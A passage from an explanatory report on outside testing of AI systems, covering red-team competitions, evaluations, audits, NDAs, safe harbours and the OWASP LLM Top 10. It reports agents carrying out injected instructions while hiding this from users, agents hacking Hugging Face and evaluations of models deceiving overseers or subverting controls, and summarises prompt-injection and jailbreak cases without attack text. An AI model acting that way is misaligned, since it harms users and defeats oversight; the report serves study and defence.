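Ahmad and colleagues list six limitations, including these three. An exercise tests a system at one moment, and developers change their systems often, so the findings may become outdated. It takes a lot of time and money, so smaller organisations may be unable to do it on this scale. Testers who spend days thinking like an abuser and reading harmful material may suffer psychologically, and the paper recommends fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

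A newly discovered jailbreak can help criminals if it leaks. Outsiders with their own research or business interests gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and this may become the most serious limitation of using outside specialists. A chemist can recognise a dangerous recipe, but only a handful of specialists may be able to judge an answer at the edge of the field, and they may not be available.

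In the white paper, a company describes its own practice and illustrates it with successes, so the paper is better evidence of what outside testing can involve than of how often it works. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set from outside and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers.

### Evaluation, review and probing

By November 2025 OpenAI was using the term "red teaming" more narrowly. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term only for detailed stress tests of safeguards, which also provide data for later automated tests, and describes three other kinds of outside assessment.

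In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation uses its own methods to assess what a model can do. Such organisations studied how long GPT-5 could work alone, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards. Several organisations also received the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

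In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's experiment instead of running their own. OpenAI had one done for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. To estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve, the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat this training, so reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results. OpenAI changed its final training process in response, and published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting others.

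In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and give structured opinions. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, they devised biological scenarios and used a version of the model that refuses nothing. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. They weren't attacking a safeguard, so this wasn't red teaming under OpenAI's newer definition. By that definition, part of what the company called red teaming for GPT-4 was expert probing.

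The shop could also pay a statistician for a methodology review, to check whether 200 test conversations support its claim about refund errors. The review would not test whether a determined fraudster can get past the £50 limit.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, and states that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor who wants another contract may still have a reason to be lenient. An assessor who declines payment still needs the company's permission to access an unreleased model.

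### Whether outsiders find what insiders miss

Ren and colleagues suggested bringing in outsiders to counter the inertia of testers who know a system too well. The idea is plausible, but most of the evidence that outsiders find more is opinion or anecdote.

Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) were mostly positive about outside assessment, and several thought it could catch problems that internal teams miss. Others questioned whether assessment firms had enough expertise, especially on biological, chemical and nuclear risks, or feared that they would become rubber stamps. The survey collected expert opinions and did not test how well outside assessment works.

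*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on an image generator, is more direct about what outside testers add. Google paid outside groups to test the model with methods they designed themselves, and it reports that their findings help it identify gaps in its internal evaluations. This is fair evidence that outsiders find problems internal tests miss, because a developer has little reason to invent gaps in its own tests. The DALL-E and GPT-4o cases suggest the same, although neither OpenAI document establishes that the company's staff had looked for those problems and failed to find them.

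Outsiders discovered EchoLeak, a serious flaw in the product of a company with a large red team. This is weaker support for using outsiders than it appears, because flaws that employees find before release are less likely to become public than flaws that outsiders find in released products. Counting only published flaws therefore underestimates what insiders find.

Employees can also find risks that their company hasn't identified. Microsoft first had more than 20 specialists, mostly its own staff, explore GPT-4 without Microsoft's safeguards. When it built Bing Chat on the model, more than 50 people from across the company tested the application in weekly rounds. They began with a list of known risks and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, still identified new ones. New testers, more hours of testing and a changed product may explain these discoveries, as well as many of the outsiders'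 discoveries.

No published study seems to have given an inside team and an outside team the same version of a system, the same access and the same amount of time, and then compared their findings. Such a study would also need judges who did not know which team had submitted each finding.

The shop could run a modest version by having both teams work separately and then comparing their lists. If its employees find 12 weaknesses and an outside firm finds 10, with 4 on both lists, they have found 18 in total. A method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30 weaknesses overall, which would leave about 12 undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are probably false, and if the teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses, the real total is higher. Even a large overlap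 is therefore only mildly reassuring, and the shop has good reason to keep looking if the overlap is small.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in outsiders a developer would not have thought to invite. At the 2023 DEF CON competition, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations, according to the *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. They included 220 students from 18 US states. The challenges were laid out like a *Jeopardy!* board. KQED reported that participants earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. One aim was to involve people who use language differently from the engineers who build the models.

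The event lasted two and a half days, and participants averaged about eight conversations each, so it tested what many people could do quickly. In a later DEF CON challenge, participants worked more like evaluators. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* describes how they looked for flaws that were not listed in the model card, the developer's summary of the model.

Two larger competitions, both on the platform of the security company Gray Swan, tested agents:

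| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | 2026 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In both, a little over 3% of attempts succeeded. The prizes came to less than $3 per success in the first and less than $5 in the second, which is cheap, although many successes were probably small variations on one another.

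*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked anonymous agents with simulated tools, and the organisers added new scenarios each week. In one, a user persuaded a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. An AI judge ruled on each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American government institutes. Every model failed in every scenario it faced. The average success rate per session was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones.

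The prizes rewarded speed, volume and first successes, which encourages people to reuse whatever works. To attract other kinds of work, the organisers also set aside $10,000 for examples of agents refusing legitimate requests and paid $100 each to the first 50 newcomers to succeed, according to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*. The ten participants with the most successes could get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

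The second competition was harder in one respect because, in most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction and also concealed this in its final answer to the user. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Newer models have replaced these, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

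For most of the models, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the competitors were still finding attacks that worked, although they may have been running out of new ideas. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of the five each came from a single person. This suggests that a few talented outside testers may be more useful to a company than a large crowd, though testing with a crowd is one way to find them.

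Competitors could also see the conversation before writing their injection, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker who plants an instruction in a review on the shop's website would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could adapt over several turns might do better.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a smaller contest in September 2025, in which 217 active players attempted 11 challenges over ten days. About 98% solved the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. Players succeeded at about 82.5% of tasks that involved manipulating the model's output and 74.6% of those that involved extracting data. Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that social engineering of a model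 is easier than extracting protected content. However, the gap is small and may only reflect how difficult the particular challenges in each set were.

Outsiders in these competitions found a great many successful attacks on models that had been through the developers' safety training. None of the competitions had the developers' own red teams attack the same targets under the same rules, so it is unclear from the results whether outsiders are better than those teams.

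### Choosing a vendor

Most companies will hire a firm instead of holding a competition, and many firms now offer AI red teaming. In February 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project published a guide for buyers, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. It covers consultants and automated tools, and is meant to help buyers distinguish meaningful tests from superficial ones that consist only of jailbreak attempts.

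The guide separates simple systems, such as chatbots that answer from company documents, from advanced ones, such as agents that use tools or keep memories between sessions. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, a vendor for a simple system should be able to hold long adversarial conversations, adopt different personas and attack the document search. For an advanced system, the vendor should also test whether an ordinary user can get the agent to run an administrator's tool, and whether an instruction planted in memory takes effect later. The shop's assistant is in the advanced group, even though it looks like a chatbot, because it has a refund tool.

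Good signs include tests written for the particular customer, new findings, results that someone else can reproduce, and human checks of serious findings. The guide warns against vendors that present stock jailbreaks as original work, promise complete coverage, examine only what the model writes and not what it does, or give scores without explaining how they calculated them. The shop's developers can check and try to improve a result such as "9 of 60 attempts led to an unauthorised refund", but they can't do that with an unexplained rating of 87 out of 100.

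A real test produces findings specific to the shop, such as the five £45 refunds that bypass human approval, with the tool requests from the log as evidence. A packaged set of jailbreak prompts would produce much the same report for the shop as for a bank or an airline. Before signing, the shop can ask for an anonymised report from an earlier exercise and have the vendor replay one of the report's findings.

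The shop can also plant a weakness to check how thoroughly the vendor tests. Suppose the developers remove the permission check on delivery notes in the test copy without telling the vendor. A vendor that reports several rude poems but misses the exposed delivery notes has probably not tested the application in any depth. Missing one planted flaw could be bad luck, so several of varying difficulty would make a fairer test. The shop must restore the permission check afterwards.

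The guide also covers how long the vendor keeps the customer's prompts and replies, who can see them, and whether the vendor passes them to another company's model. This matters because a red-team report on the shop would be very useful to a thief.

The German security firm usd criticised the guide soon after publication in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). The firm calls the guide solid but objects that even an apparently simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. It also considers the guide too focused on automated tools and on AI alone, when the websites and permissions around a model need testing too. The firm sells expert-led tests, so it has a commercial reason to favour them, but the Meta support assistant supports its point about testing more than the model. By Meta's account, the flaw there was in ordinary code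 next to the AI.

### The outside auditors of 2026

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls for the most advanced models. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports.

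The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced dates agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reports in September had listed Elon Musk's xAI instead of SpaceX. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

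An auditor, unlike a red team, checks whether a company does what it has promised. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the material an outside audit may examine, including datasets, models, technical documents and system logs, and mentions interviews with the people involved. At the shop, an auditor might take a sample of refunds over £50 and confirm that an employee approved each one. This audit would not flag the five £45 refunds, because nobody broke the approval rule, but a red team would report them because the shop lost the money.

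An audit can also find a problem that a red team misses. A red team might fail to obtain a large refund in two weeks, while the auditor discovers that the approvals log has been switched off since March. Auditors can also commission attacks to test whether a control works, and the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to allow that. A company could therefore meet the commitment with anything from a document review to a full red-team exercise.

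The conclusions the auditors can draw will depend on the standards they use. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, though the companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for the minimum internal standards, so some auditors may start work before the company has settled the rules they are supposed to check.

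## Non-disclosure agreements and the right to publish

Outside testers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what they may reveal about the system, the findings or the agreement itself. A tester who finds a serious problem may therefore not be free to tell anyone except the company. Under an NDA, a company can show testers things it hides from the public, but it often also gains some control over what they publish. In autumn 2026, AI developers and their evaluators disagreed openly about how much control companies should have.

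### What an NDA covers

If the shop hires a security firm to test its assistant before launch, the NDA would almost certainly cover the unreleased system, including the test copy, the system prompt and the refund tool. It would probably cover the outputs too, since a reply can reveal the system prompt. It might also cover the findings, even though the firm produced them. In that case, the firm could tell the shop that five £45 refunds get past human approval, but could not mention this at a conference. If the NDA also covers the contract, readers of the firm's published report may never learn that the shop had the right to delete paragraphs from it.

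An NDA restricts what testers can disclose. It is separate from the rules of engagement, which limit what they do during the exercise, and from ownership of the report. A company can let testers publish a report it owns or forbid them to publish one they own.

### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI's November 2025 post on external testing includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ, and omitted clauses could change the excerpts' effect. The excerpts also seem to come from more than one contract, because two passages call the tester a "Supplier", while another refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" and has different rules.

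The supplier terms allow testers to use their own work for research, teaching or academic papers on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI must review and approve the text in writing before anyone publishes it. Even a paper that contains nothing confidential therefore needs approval. OpenAI says in the post that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the printed clause does not limit it to those grounds. The clause also sets no deadline for a reply, so a tester who never gets one cannot publish.

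The same passage makes the outputs of non-public models confidential, along with anything the tester discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that version by the date the tester proposes to publish. Suppose a tester gets a dangerous answer from an early version in March, and OpenAI releases a later version in May. In June the answer is still confidential, because OpenAI never released the version that gave it. This matters in practice because outside testers often work on early versions with fewer safeguards.

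The supplier terms also define confidential information to include almost anything the tester learns about OpenAI during the work, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. They exempt information that becomes public through no fault of the tester, that the tester can show they already had, or that they receive from somebody entitled to pass it on. The tester may use confidential information only to do the job. Read literally, this means a tester who invents a new attack method while working for OpenAI cannot use it in a paid test of another company's model.

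The researcher terms are looser. Confidentiality ends two years after each piece of information is disclosed, except that a trade secret stays protected as long as it remains one. Researchers may publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a generally available version. They may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That exception would not cover researchers who disclose information only because they think the public should know it.

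| What the tester wants to publish | Before the model's release | After release, supplier terms | After release, researcher terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from the version the public receives | Needs written approval | Needs written approval | Needs no approval for non-commercial research |
| Results from an early version the public never receives | Needs written approval | Needs written approval | Needs written approval until two years have passed, or for longer if it is a trade secret |

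Someone who has not signed a non-disclosure agreement can open an account on the day of release, find the same flaw as a red teamer and write about it without asking OpenAI. The people who know a model best can therefore be less free to discuss it than an ordinary user.

OpenAI does approve publications. Its examples include reports on GPT-5 by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, and by the security company Irregular, as well as a report on o1 by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. These reports don't show how many drafts OpenAI refused or what the approved ones contained before review.

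### Why testers accept secrecy

The argument for confidentiality starts from the premise that good testing requires access to confidential information. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, found this when they investigated a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on a partial record.

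The next premise is that companies will share less if their secrets might get out. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals, according to the people Reuters spoke to. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The premise is true largely because the companies can choose how much access to give. If a law required them to give evaluators access, they could not threaten to withhold it, although they would still have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods from competitors.

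The argument also relies on the claim that unfixed flaws help attackers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example. Government testers from CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. At first they thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting either one. But when they combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent, the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. If the testers had published their first assessment immediately, they would have given attackers most of a working method while believing it was harmless.

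These premises justify keeping trade secrets out of a report and keeping a flaw quiet until the company has had time to fix it, but not giving the company a general right to approve the report. A thief learns very little from the statement that 9 of 60 attempts on the shop's old refund tool succeeded, and a competitor learns nothing about how to build a better tool.

### What a right to block does to the evidence

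People trust an outside report partly because it could have been unfavourable. A company's power to block publication affects that trust, but does not necessarily make a favourable report worthless.

Suppose that 50 of 100 assistants have a serious flaw, and that assessors find it in 40 of them and never report a flaw that isn't there. The 50 sound assistants and 10 flawed ones get clean reports, so 83% of clean reports are right. If the companies can block reports of flaws, the 40 warnings are not published, but 83% of the clean reports are still right.

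Suppose each company hires five assessors and publishes whichever report it prefers. If the assessors make their mistakes independently, a flawed assistant gets at least one clean report with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. About 34 flawed assistants now have a clean report, as do the 50 sound ones, so a clean report is right only 60% of the time. A right to block publication therefore mainly removes warnings. It makes clean reports less reliable when the company can also choose which assessments to make public, or when assessors soften their reports to get them approved.

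The 40 companies that blocked a report have published nothing. If customers knew that these companies had commissioned assessments, they could draw conclusions from the missing reports. But if the contract is also secret, customers can't distinguish these companies from ones that never hired an assessor.

A company can also influence a report without any right to block it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood were unusually frank about this after the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the two evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that some of their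 drafting and redaction decisions took into account the risk that developers might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

Money does not explain this, since METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

### Time limits and redactions

Several contract terms can protect secrets without giving the company a veto over publication. One is a time limit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for outside assessment OpenAI published in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the vendor 90 days. A fixed date is important for AI applications because some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, have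 no complete fix, so a tester who has to wait for one may never be allowed to publish.

A time limit doesn't help with trade secrets, which may still be valuable years later. For these, a contract can let the company redact categories of information agreed in advance, while leaving the conclusions to the evaluator. It can also allow the evaluator to tell readers that the company made redactions and how much they matter.

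Redactions have mattered more in some of METR's reviews than in others. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it saw the full text and judged the redactions justified on balance. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's account of misalignment in high-stakes settings, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

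The hardest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't interpret that evidence for themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

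Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a harder case than unfixed flaws, because no fix will ever make the information safe to publish. Withholding it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

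Even so, the company did not use its redactions to suppress disagreement. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The shop can write a much simpler agreement. It could keep customer records and payment system details confidential indefinitely, and each flaw confidential until the developers fix it or 90 days pass. The security firm could then publish its methods and results, with anything still confidential redacted. The agreement should also let the firm report a flaw in the underlying model to the company that supplies it, since that company's other customers could otherwise remain exposed.

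### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon called for "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". But Reuters' sources said that in private negotiations both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions with evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

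Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows evaluators the information and lets them report on it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to the same article, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

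Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the contract fixes the categories for redaction in advance, and that METR's embedded team may not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

These terms do not apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. The company is creating three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at this level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires approval only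 for new evaluators, while they learn how its models work. That may be reasonable for a first project, but a newcomer's favourable report deserves less weight than one from METR.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners are there by law, so the bank cannot choose or remove them, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

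The heavily redacted November assessment should not count for or against these terms. McCandlish describes it as separate work that began well before the embedded programme, and Anthropic had a broader right to redact it.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and two research groups that study the behaviour and inner workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own terms. Those for Apollo and Transluce are the most detailed, and they differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways:

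| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
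| Other limits on publication | None on findings about risks, incidents and practices | Employees' statements need confirmation | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| May it explain the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

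Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a safety monitor was off for a week. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can publish it. If Apollo has no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives the company a say over evidence from people who may know about its failures. OpenAI also chooses which employees the team can interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This requirement might well deter an engineer from raising a complaint about management.

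Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, has editorial control of its report, and will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can appeal a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. But OpenAI must approve the staff involved, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if the worst result the committee receives is about one of them.

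METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, more as a consultant than an auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns.

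Critics objected that none of this was the access Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an assessment is not truly independent if the company decides much of what the assessors may investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They know the company well but have a grievance against it.

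OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first point is fair. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said much the same about access and reporting. Evaluators have begun to propose their own standards. In a public letter, more than 200 researchers asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

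As written, the terms for METR at Anthropic and those for Apollo and Transluce let neither company suppress a conclusion about a released model just because it is unwelcome. That is a clear improvement on the 2025 supplier terms. The two companies differ more in what evaluators can see and whom they can ask, and a right to publish helps little if evaluators never find out about a problem.

### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

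Many people who test AI applications use an ordinary account and never sign an NDA. This leaves them free to publish, but the company can still act against them. Terms of service often forbid bypassing a product's safeguards, so a researcher who shows that a shop's AI assistant leaks addresses may lose the account or receive a lawyer's letter.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) propose that AI developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules for disclosing their findings (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbour). Without the second promise, a company could still end the research by closing the account. Longpre and colleagues also doubt that special access programmes for researchers are an adequate substitute, because the companies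 choose who takes part.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers in advance, or someone outside the company could review appeals against suspensions. The rules can also exclude anyone who harms users or keeps their data. A harder problem is that the promise binds only the company that makes it. The shop could promise not to sue a researcher, but it could not make that promise for the courier whose system the researcher entered along the way.

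*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up paper by Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre that passes reports on to everyone affected. The centre would be useful because many products share the same model, and a method that works on one model may also work on others. A researcher who told only the shop about a flaw in its rented model would leave other businesses unaware of it. Sharing reports would also tell more people about unfixed flaws, so the centre would have to decide carefully who receives each report and when.

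### What bounties leave out

Bug bounties already provide some of this, but their rules also define which flaws count. OpenAI's bounty programme for safety flaws does not reward general jailbreaks without a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. For example, it excludes getting a model to use rude language or to give information anyone could easily find with a search engine. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they provide a direct path to user harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them.

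These limits spare staff from reading thousands of trivial reports, but they also discourage work on problems that have no single fix. If the shop used similar rules, it would pay for a message that makes the assistant reveal an address, but probably not for 500 conversations showing that the assistant gives worse legal advice to customers who write poor English. Researchers who want to study the quality of that advice need permission to test and publish more than they need a reward.

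OpenAI's policy on flaws it finds in other organisations' software allows it to disclose a flaw when this is essential to protect users or the public interest. It may also disclose when there is a material disagreement about severity or patching. Its 2025 supplier terms gave testers no similar right. The situations differ somewhat because those testers received confidential access in exchange for their promises, but an evaluator could reasonably ask for an equivalent exception.

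### Cathedral and Anthropic

Researchers and companies can disagree about the rules, as a dispute in October 2026 showed. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations.

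Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research. Each company had a financial interest in its version, because a young security company gains customers when its target is famous, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Cathedral used AI agents to attack the sort of business software that any large company uses, rather than a model, so the result is not evidence of whether Claude resists prompt injection or social engineering. It belongs with conventional penetration testing, except that nobody agreed the scope with Anthropic's security staff beforehand, which a hired firm would have done.

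The two sides' main claims can both be true, since Cathedral may have found a serious weakness and broken the bounty rules in the process. A safe harbour usually protects only researchers who stay within the stated rules, and those rules are least likely to be clear when the intrusion goes through another company's software. Salary records and customers' details also belong to people who never agreed to take part in a test. A researcher can usually prove that records are exposed by opening just one, or a canary that the company has planted among them, and every further record they open makes it harder to argue that the purpose was research.

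## The OWASP Top 10 as a list of risks

Testers, vendors and bounty programmes need shared names for the flaws they look for. Many take them from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Its third edition is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing software, auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline.

### What a risk category is

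A risk category names a kind of weakness or harm, not an attack method or a test. Suppose a thief poses as Ruth and gets her parcel-locker code from the shop's AI assistant. The category is Sensitive Information Disclosure, and the method is a false identity. The test is to log in as Tom, ask for Ruth's code and check the server log. Another method could have caused the same harm, and a false identity could also have led to a different harm, such as an unauthorised refund.

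OWASP treats prompt injection as a vulnerability, which the shop's assistant has even when nobody is attacking it, although Prompt Injection is one of two names among the ten that sound like attacks. The other is Data and Model Poisoning.

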